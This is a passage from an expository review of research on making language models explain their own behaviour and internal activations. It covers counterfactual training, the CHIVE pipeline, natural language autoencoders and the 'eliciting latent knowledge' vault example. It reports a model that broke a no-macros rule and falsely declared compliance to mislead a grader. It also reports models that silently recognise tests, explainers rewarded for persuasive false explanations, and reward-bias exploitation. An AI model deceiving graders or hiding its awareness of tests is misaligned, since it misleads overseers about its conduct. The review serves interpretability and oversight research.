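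Whether training should change a model's behaviour depends on what the explanation is for. A company that publishes a rule about refusals is partly making a promise, so it wants its model to follow the rule. But when a model explains a finding, changing its behaviour could destroy what the explanation was supposed to report. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discourage effective strategies that are hard to put into words. A chess program trained this way might stop playing AlphaZero's bishop detour because it could not justify the move. Its explanations would then match its play, but people could no longer learn the manoeuvre from it. When training models to explain findings, developers should therefore keep *λ* at 0 and check that the behaviour has not changed.

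The experiments also give little reason to use behaviour training to improve explanations. After behaviour training, Gemini's predictions were worse with the stated rules than without them, with a normalised simulatability gain of −0.29. The gain was 0.81 after explanation training and 0.66 after training both, where attacks succeeded 3.5% of the time. On the requests written by Gemini, a comparison model trained by a judge without access to the stated rules did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model. Behaviour training also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

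A model can also achieve perfect consistency trivially, for example by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. In early runs, models often drifted towards saying that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict and predicts almost nothing. Pres and colleagues countered this with more structured questions, the divided jury and a penalty for needless refusals. The training data also has to include both requests that fall under the rule and requests that don't. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so its replies gave no way to tell a precise rule about refusals from a vague one.

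### A separate explainer, tested with people

Another option is to leave the original model alone and train a second one to describe it. Malladi and Srivastava do this in *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (ICML 2026) with OPeX, an explainer with 8 billion parameters. OPeX's reward measures whether a reader can work out the original model's predictions, both on examples it has seen (*recoverability*) and on new ones (*simulatability*).

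OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, higher than much larger models and explanations written by people. The gap between the two scores is a reason to reward both, because a description can fit every example it was based on and still mislead readers about new examples.

The studies of Counterfactual Simulation Training and Self-CTRL used only language models as readers. Malladi and Srivastava also tested OPeX with people, and their classification accuracy was 15% higher with its explanations than with competent alternatives. This is direct evidence that optimising for prediction can produce explanations that help people. OPeX learns only from the original model's inputs and outputs, so its explanations may not describe how that model works, but it also doesn't need the model to explain itself.

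### How far the gains carry over

The methods differ most in what they reward and in how far the improvement extends beyond the training data:

| Method | What earns the reward | Test material | Where the gain carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* | Mentioning an insertion exactly when it changed the answer | Random words and user opinions | To new tasks, but only weakly between kinds of insertion |
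| Hase and Potts | A correct prediction from the chain of thought | Planted hints and related questions | To new hints and datasets, but not between hints and related questions |
| Pres and colleagues | Agreement between explanation and behaviour | Coin flips and refusals | To new coins and new categories of request |
| Malladi and Srivastava | Correct predictions on seen and new examples | Structured data and text | To new examples and human readers |

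A small change in the type of influence can make the training ineffective. Hase and Potts tried hints against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. The score rose only from 53% to 57% for these hints, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, a Llama model trained only on random adverbs became slightly better at reporting the effect of a user's opinion. Training on opinions did not help it with adverbs, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. If these models had learned a general ability to notice what influences them, the gains should have been more even across types of influence.

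### Explanations that follow a changing model

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so explanations collected before training gradually become out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on such explanations can still describe its current behaviour better than the behaviour it was trained to describe.

Researchers asked Qwen3-8B how its answer would change if a hint were removed, and trained it to give the reply that was correct for the original model. A second part of the loss penalised changes in its ordinary answers, but some occurred anyway. Suppose the original model gave answer A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model gives B both times. The trained model will say that its answer would change if it has only learned to describe the original, and that nothing would change if it is describing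 itself.

On new questions where the two versions differed in this way, the trained model's explanation fitted its own current behaviour 79% of the time for exam questions with hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's conduct and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*.

The effect seems to depend on the training explanations staying mostly correct for the model as it changes. To find out how correct they must be, the researchers generated new explanations at every training step and deliberately made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right. At 60% or below, the model could no longer explain either itself or the original model well. The penalty on changed behaviour matters for the same reason. Without it, the model's behaviour soon matched the original's in only about 54% of cases, and the model ended up explaining the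 original better than itself.

A likely reason is that reporting what it would do itself is a simpler rule for the model to learn than memorising the habits of a slightly different model, as long as the rule fits most of the training examples. Guo and colleagues found support for this by copying activations inside the model from one question to another and measuring the effect on the answer and the explanation. Copies that shifted the answer also tended to shift the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, against 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is some evidence that the explanation draws on the same computation as the answer, which a prediction score does not provide.

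The explanations used for training can come from a different model. The researchers trained Qwen on explanations that were correct for Llama 3.1 8B, while still penalising changes in Qwen's behaviour. Qwen then described itself better than it described Llama, although its accuracy about itself was 69%, compared with 88% when it was trained on explanations that were correct for Qwen. This result does not fit easily with the 70% threshold, because the two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. Perhaps random errors do more harm than another model's systematic ones. Guo and colleagues also found evidence against their hypothesis when they varied the learning rate, and they call their account incomplete.

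Coupling between a model's explanations and its behaviour would be valuable to developers because they routinely train models further for other purposes. In one experiment, a model learned answers to nonsense questions while it learned to explain its answers to real ones. It explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions with 90.5% accuracy, despite never having seen explanations for them. A model without the nonsense training did so only at chance level. The explanations also changed to match when additional training made a model more inclined to agree with users. A developer could therefore use them to notice side effects of training, at least for the single type of question on which each model learned to explain itself.

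### Finding causes that nobody planted

Outside hint experiments, people who see a model do something odd usually have no idea what caused it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find and explain such cases automatically. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. It answers each one 30 times.
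2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour. It also writes a yes-or-no question for counting how often the behaviour occurs.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. For each edit, it collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers discard the weaker cases.

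A user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma worked through each step correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator changed only the parameter names, to a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

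Further edits narrowed down the cause. The names "upper" and "lower" still produced the error 57% of the time, but replacing either "max" or "min" with a neutral name made it rare. Removing the rest of the script made no difference. Even with a comment explaining what the two parameters really did, the error rate was 73%. Two names that together suggested a range outweighed Gemma's own arithmetic. Few readers would have guessed this explanation from the answer, and a programmer can use it.

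CHIVE also finds unfaithful chains of thought without planting anything. When a user asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time. Its chain of thought mentioned that the show was a big hit. With the show at the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn these effects into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop everything in between. With 30 answers before an edit and 30 after, the measured change can have a standard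 error of up to 13 points, so the wide gap keeps most labels from depending on chance. The false claims are hard to dismiss, since the investigator had chosen to test each one.

### No help from reading activations

With these claims, Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn a model's activations into descriptions people can read: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. A predictor read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. It either worked from the conversation alone or could also use one of the tools up to five times. The scores give the chance that the predictor ranked a random true claim above a random false one:

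| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools clearly made Gemini's predictions worse. More tool calls and a night of automatic prompt tuning by Claude Fable 5 made no difference. The result was the same when Qwen3-8B replaced Gemma as the model under study.

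The tools' output usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The autoencoder's descriptions included that causal link for only three of the 479 true claims for Gemma. In one failure, Gemma was calling a tool for the streaming site Twitch and filled in the channel name "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default value of a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

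These tools have helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual habit. In those tests, the activations often contain a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, which reveals the secret. But the causes that CHIVE finds are already in the prompt, where any reader can see them.

The test allowed the predictor to read activations but not to change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment. It therefore doesn't measure how well researchers could do by intervening. It also doesn't show whether the tools help with questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested. But there is little reason to trust a tool on such questions if it adds nothing when the answer can be checked.

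### Predicting is easier to train than explaining

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on CHIVE's investigations, in two ways. In the first, they showed a model its own conversation and a claim, and trained it to say whether the claim was true. In the second, they asked the model why it had behaved as it did and trained it to reproduce the investigator's full report, including causes, experiments and rejected hypotheses. They trained Qwen3-8B, which Opus had investigated, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which had investigated itself. At Opus's prices, each investigation for training cost about $0.90, and the 28,330 investigations of the smaller model cost about $26,000 in total.

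Training on yes-or-no predictions improved both models in every test. On new investigations, they came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8 on the same scale as in the table above, including on conversations from a different source. The skill also carried over to planted hints, although the training had not targeted them. The full reports gave mixed results. This table shows how often the trained models said that a hint had mattered, first when it really had and then when it had not:

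| Model and type of hint | Yes-or-no question | Open explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 82% and 9% | 84% and 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hints | 83% and 53% | 59% and 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 11% and 0% | 61% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hints | 45% and 1% | 70% and 29% |

The smaller model's explanations cited hints about equally often whether or not the hints had mattered. The larger model learned to tell the difference, and its explanations were right 68% of the time. Its yes-or-no answers imply a slightly lower figure, about 64%, because it answered yes too rarely. Yes-or-no training therefore doesn't always work better, and the gap between the two methods might narrow in more capable models.

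The explanations did worse on new investigations. Karvonen and colleagues asked five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, to judge the claims with and without the explanations. Before the explaining models were trained, their explanations made no difference. After training, they helped the weakest predictors and misled the strongest. The trained models confidently described specific edits and their effects, but were often wrong. Such explanations can do little harm to a weak predictor, but a strong one already does well from the conversation alone, so they mainly risk changing its correct answers.

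The training format may have taught the model to invent results. The investigator's reports contain measured results, such as the 57% error rate for "upper" and "lower", but the model was trained to write them without running any experiments. A yes-or-no answer leaves no room for invented detail, and its label comes directly from an experiment.

These results conflict with Mayne and colleagues' more encouraging results, in which models mostly explained decisions about records with a few listed features. CHIVE's cases are oddities and mistakes in long conversations, which have many possible causes.

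The models also showed no sign of predicting themselves better than another model could. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same held with the roles reversed. An earlier study of the same two models found that each had an advantage in explaining itself, but only for planted hints. Guo and colleagues likewise observed the coupling in narrow tasks where each model answered one type of question. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that on a broader range of behaviour, a model may need much more data to learn its general tendencies before any inside knowledge improves its predictions.

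So far, developers have found it easier to train a model to predict its own behaviour than to explain it. The predictions have little value in themselves, because anyone who can run the model can make an edit and see what happens, but they could help to decide which edits to try first. Someone investigating an odd answer could ask the model for possible causes, have it estimate which edits would change the answer, and then test the most promising ones. An open-ended explanation is good enough as a source of ideas here, because the tests will expose a wrong one. A reader who has only the explanation can't check it this way, and the results with the strongest predictors suggest that even an expert could be misled.

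## Training a model to put its internal states into words

Researchers can also check an explanation against a model's activations instead of its behaviour, since activations may reveal things that the model represents but never writes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model's instructions ruled out macros, a kind of shortcut in code, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. Its written output did not explain the line, but descriptions generated from its activations referred to misleading a grader.

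To train a model to write such descriptions, researchers can supply correct answers obtained by other means. If they have none, they can have a second model try to rebuild the activation from the description.

### Learning from known answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

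| Question | Example | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does a feature encode? | A feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" encodes city names | Published labels, based on the text to which each feature responds most |
| What happens when an activation is altered? | In "Paris is the capital of", an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the original | Running the target with the replacement |
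| Which input words mattered? | A multiple-choice question ends with "Hint: B" | Running the target without the hint |

A feature here is a direction in the activations. Researchers find features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Li and colleagues asked about a feature by inserting its vector into the explainer's prompt where a word's representation would normally go. The explainer starts as a copy of the target model, and training changes only the copy, so the explainer learns to describe the model it was before that training.

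A model can learn to describe its own features from few examples. Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score after training on 0.8% of the available data, which was 1,024 features from each layer (one stage of the computation), or about 32,000 in all. With the same amount of data, Qwen3-8B reached only 35% of its final score at describing the same Llama features, and that final score was lower than Llama's.

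To score a description, another model uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word of a text. The score is the correlation with the real responses, multiplied by 100. These are the results for explainers of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
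| Llama 3.1 70B with a pre-trained converter | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The target model explained itself better than a 70-billion-parameter model, nine times its size, did. Li and colleagues call this privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative with slightly different training, did about as well as the target, and the 70-billion-parameter model caught up on features once it had a converter that translated the target's activations into its own. Much of the advantage may therefore come from the explainer and the target storing information in the same format.

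When the researchers altered Qwen's activations, Qwen predicted its own new answers exactly in 64.0% of cases, and Llama predicted them in 54.1%. But Qwen still scored 59.9% when the researchers withheld the activation, so it based most of its predictions on the rest of the question. With hints, Qwen was right about itself 62.7% of the time. It was right about Llama 33.1% of the time, while Llama was right about itself only 18.2% of the time, so a more capable model can explain another model better than that model explains itself.

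The method also inherits the faults of whatever supplies its answers. When Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero, they attributed only 27 of the failures to the explainer. They attributed most of the others to bad labels, inconsistent scoring or features that were inherently hard to predict.

*Activation oracles* extend supervised training to open questions, such as whether a model believes it is being tested. They learn from activations paired with questions that researchers can answer from the text the model read. A question can lead an oracle to invent an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unrelated theory about memorable brand names. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, changed the training in four ways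 to reduce invention and vagueness. The oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. In a test from *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle read a model's activations just before the model answered A or B and tried to predict the answer. It scored 0.55, where guessing would score 0.5.

### Rebuilding the activation from a description

A natural language autoencoder needs no correct answers. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the target:

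1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

Training minimises

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which a smaller error earns a higher reward. Researchers report progress as the *fraction of variance explained*:

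FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.80 and the autoencoder gives an error of 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.80 = 0.70.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, only that the reconstructor can decode it. In some early experiments, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and summarises what a language model would have to be representing internally at the point where each piece stops. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

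During reinforcement learning, a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from the way it wrote after the warm start. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Cetin and colleagues used to compare their teacher with its student. The warm start and the penalty keep the text fluent, but they do nothing to make it accurate. They also bias it towards one model's guesses about what another might be thinking. By the end of training, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

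The two halves could still develop a private code in which ordinary words carry meanings that no reader would suspect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. But a code did develop when Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of.

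### What the descriptions have revealed

Earlier work had found "rabbit" in Claude's activations before Claude wrote the second line of a couplet. The verbaliser found the same plan in Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation at the end of the first line. Claude then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other endings were incoherent, so the edit did not give Claude a complete new plan.

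The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so the edit might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Claude had to give an odd number, but it could see from its instructions that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

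The descriptions were most useful in tracing a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Claude seemed to be treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The descriptions led the researchers to guess that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

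The descriptions also suggest that models recognize tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 points from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the description of any of them referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never expressed suspicion in its output. The rate for ordinary coding sessions was 4% (two of 50), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

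### Invented details

The descriptions are much better on themes than on specifics. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that the performer Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text gave someone's real name, but contained the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

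Lek and colleagues split descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic had released into separate claims and compared each claim with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. These figures may overstate the error rate, because a correct claim about the model's processing might also lack support in the text. The descriptions were still useful for prediction, since a language model given only the descriptions could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

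More training does not solve the problem of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of such claims stayed roughly flat during training for their Claude models. When Lek and colleagues trained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

False details survive training because they barely affect the reconstruction. Dingeto changed specific claims one at a time in descriptions from a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, and found that only about 2% of the changes detectably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test is insensitive. In one control, it detected a topic in only 28% of the cases where the topic was known to be present.

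Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to choose which description best fits an activation. It chose the right description over one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the other description differed only in a single false claim, it chose the original 60.2% of the time, but this result rests on 35 cases and is only 1.5 standard errors above chance. Denamganaï also assumes that the original description is true. If most claims in these descriptions are unsupported, as Lek and colleagues found, many of the comparisons may have been between two false statements.

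### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem goes deeper than invented details. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A description scores well if the reconstructor can use it to rebuild the activation.
2. To do that, the reconstructor needs to know which state the description refers to. It doesn't need to know what the state does.
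3. A clause about what the state does therefore earns credit only for bringing the reconstruction closer to the target. A false clause that brings it equally close earns the same credit.
4. A description is a faithful explanation only if the state really plays the role that the description gives it.
5. A high score is therefore no proof of a faithful explanation.

Suppose a description reads, "This state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The first clause may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

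Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could reply that they never treated the score as proof. They state that the loss does not require any connection in meaning between the text and the activation, and they checked each case study by other methods. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this but object that such checks are missing where people most need them. Researchers could search the training data for the cause of the Russian replies, but they have no record of whether a model has a hidden goal or believes it is being tested.

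A second reply is that words about a state's role do affect the reconstruction, as the change from "rewarded" to "penalised" showed. Šekrst and Geld answer that this shows only that the new word describes a different state. Only Claude's change of behaviour, not the reconstruction score, tested the state's role. This answer seems right, but it also means that they overstate their case when they call the score "completely insensitive" to such clauses. If an activation encodes that even numbers earn a reward, a description that includes this fact should be easier to decode. The score can therefore favour a true account of a state's role, but it can't guarantee that an account is true.

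Removing true claims from a description harms reconstruction more than removing false ones, which the defenders could also cite as support. But the claims in that experiment were all about the input text. Removing false claims on a related subject also did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness in meaning instead of truth.

The dispute matters most for awareness of tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their measure fell when they made prompts more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the activations towards test awareness and fell when they pushed them away from it. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing "this prompt looks artificial" would respond in the same way. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by using odd-looking requests from real users and realistic prompts that are tests. Until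 someone does so, the evidence supports the existence of a state that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not calling that state a belief.

### Better training and harder tests

Part of the problem is that the reconstructor has to produce a single best guess. Suppose an activation may point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly narrows this to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the best guess and gets no credit. In Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor instead receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise, so narrowing the direction to left or right helps. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, a Swiss open model, while the descriptions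 remained about as useful for prediction.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbaliser activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier positions in the text. In a short final phase of training, they also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The verbaliser's claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbaliser avoided errors by becoming vague. For an announcement that mentioned a Korean language programme and Cornell gift cards, the ordinary verbaliser invented connections to Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The one trained for accuracy throughout described it as an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

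Their new tests are closer to what an investigator would want to know:

- **Unstated knowledge.** Qwen3-8B was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essay alone, so the descriptions have less to add for a stronger model.
- **Fabrication.** When a broken tool led Qwen to invent a record, some descriptions included phrases such as "mock license records". Results varied too much between training runs to compare methods.
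- **Influence of a hint.** A judge had to decide from a description whether a misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither the improvements nor training beyond the first 100 steps helped.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That would also fit the null result for these tools in CHIVE. They found that longer training made some other abilities worse, including naming the method behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

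Other researchers have used autoencoders to find out how additional training changed a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a version trained to conceal a secret word. The autoencoder's descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models tested. The method is not yet as good as the best ways of comparing models, but an autoencoder made for the original model usually also works on a lightly retrained version.

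Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead, by training it to store chosen facts in a form that a simple classifier can read and use to check the description. In one test, an adversary edited descriptions so that they contained false statements but could still be used to reconstruct the model's internal state well. The classifier gave true claims a higher score than false ones 95% of the time, compared with 51% for a model without the special training. The model had only 160 million parameters. Developers also have to choose the facts in advance, so the method can't reveal a goal that nobody thought of.

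### What to infer and what to check first

A reader can treat a recurring theme as a good clue to what the model represents at that point. Names, numbers and quotations need checking, and a statement of purpose, such as "the model is trying to mislead the grader", is only a hypothesis.

A theme's absence from the descriptions proves very little. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than Claude's own words did, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 points from a long response. The choice of layer also matters. In a model trained to exploit the biases of its scoring system, an autoencoder at one layer produced descriptions that mentioned such systems, but one at a later layer did not. Activation oracles have the same weakness. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots in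 which an oracle fails to report a concept that the activation contains.

The cheapest checks should come first:

1. **Compare claims about the input with the input.** This exposes invented details and gives an error rate. Šekrst and Geld would treat that rate as a minimum for claims about the model's processing, which are harder to check.
2. **Look at neighbouring words.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in descriptions of nearby activations.
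3. **Change the prompt.** If the suspected cause is in the prompt, removing it and running the model again tests the cause directly.
4. **Change the description.** For a claim about what a state does, Šekrst and Geld suggest editing the relevant clause and passing both versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score gives the clause no support. If it does, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

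Researchers should compare the results of the last test with the effects of random changes of the same size, because disturbing an activation can alter an answer whatever the description contains. They should also decide in advance what behaviour would count against the claim. This is easy for "the model will rhyme with rabbit", but for "the model believes this is a test" they first have to work out what the model would do differently if it only found the prompt strange.

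## How an explainer learns to persuade instead

If people score a model's explanations by how good they seem, reinforcement learning teaches the model to write explanations that people believe. Many of these will be true, because true explanations are often convincing. But a false explanation that convinces readers equally well gets the same score, so the training doesn't favor the true one.

Suppose the explainer can also tell the invented novice and expert, who are learning AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, a false explanation, that White moves the bishop twice to waste a turn so that Black has to commit to a plan first. This explanation is short and sounds like something a coach would say. The table compares the earlier score, based on success in a later test, with a reward for belief, based on the percentage of readers who say they are convinced. Each minute of reading still subtracts one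 point.

| Reader | Explanation | Reading time | Convinced | Reward for belief | Pass the test | Reward for test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Short | 2 minutes | 50% | 48 | 10% | 8 |
| Novice | Full | 15 minutes | 70% | 55 | 45% | 30 |
| Novice | False | 2 minutes | 90% | 88 | 5% | 3 |
| Expert | Short | 1 minute | 80% | 79 | 60% | 59 |
| Expert | Full | 8 minutes | 85% | 77 | 64% | 56 |
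| Expert | False | 1 minute | 85% | 84 | 45% | 44 |

With both readers, the false explanation gets the highest reward for belief but the lowest for test success. Readers who believe it do worse on the test because they look for ways to waste a turn and overlook the threats that matter. The test has to use new positions because, in the original position, the false explanation supports the same bishop move as the true ones.

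Developers commonly train language models on approval, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers the reward model scores highly. The ratings can be a weak signal even before a model learns to exploit them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters in two datasets were inconsistent, and that their inconsistencies leaned in one direction. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Those ratings concerned values, and ratings of factual explanations may be more consistent.

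### Two reporters with the same score

A test on new cases requires a source of correct answers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) considered the situation where no such source exists. They asked how developers could train a system to tell people what it knows about things they cannot check.

In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video, the system must represent the tampering, so its internal state in some sense contains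 the information that the diamond is gone. The developers therefore train an additional part, the *reporter*, to read that internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

They can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on these:

- The *direct translator* finds what the system has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms. For instance, if the system keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
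- The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

If a thief visibly carries off the diamond, both reporters answer that it is gone. If the thief has undetectably tampered with the camera, only the direct translator gives that answer. But the training data contains no reliable examples of such tampering, because people could not have labelled them correctly. If the labels are correct, both reporters therefore get the same score, and the data does not determine which one training will produce. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. If people mislabel 3 videos in 100, the simulator scores 100 and the translator scores 97.

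Christiano and colleagues then went through possible remedies and looked for a counterexample to each, meaning a situation in which a bad reporter would still score perfectly.

Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then labels the video truthfully. People might be able to think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator uses number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong. A reporter that checks all hundred flaws gets it right, but it still reasons only with ideas that people have, so it would miss an attack that relied on a property of transistors unknown to anyone.

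Another remedy is to have AI assistants teach people what they are missing, perhaps by debating each other. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that such assistants work well and are honest. Their counterexample is that training a network may take fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through any process people can follow. For example, a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could take far more resources to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. If similar resources went into the vault's system and the assistants, the vault's system could know things that even well-assisted people do not.

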